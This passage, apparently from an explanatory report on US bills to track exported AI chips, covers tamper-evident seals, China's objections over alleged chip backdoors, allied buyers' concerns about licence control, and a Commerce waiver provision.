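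Ansari suggests designing chips to reveal tampering, a more modest goal than making chips that nobody can break into. Inspectors of nuclear material already rely heavily on seals and other measures that do this. An inspector who found a broken seal would know that someone had tried to interfere, even if the attempt had succeeded. Seals suit chips that stay at a known site, but they can't help with chips that have disappeared.

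China has objected to both the tracking and the wider controls. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and pointed to American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later Beijing denounced the three bills, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

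Supporters of the bills may not mind if Chinese buyers distrust American chips, but the Act would also cover exports to friendly countries. A data-centre owner there could reasonably ask who would control a weekly licence that its chips needed, particularly after the sudden limits on Ukraine's Starlink terminals. Location pings wouldn't give Washington the power to shut the chips down by withholding a licence.

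Some buyers might still prefer a foreign chip that doesn't report to anyone. The June version would let Commerce waive the requirements if they put American firms at an undue disadvantage, conflict with national security, and leave a problem with foreign chips that other export powers can't solve. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and supporting figures.
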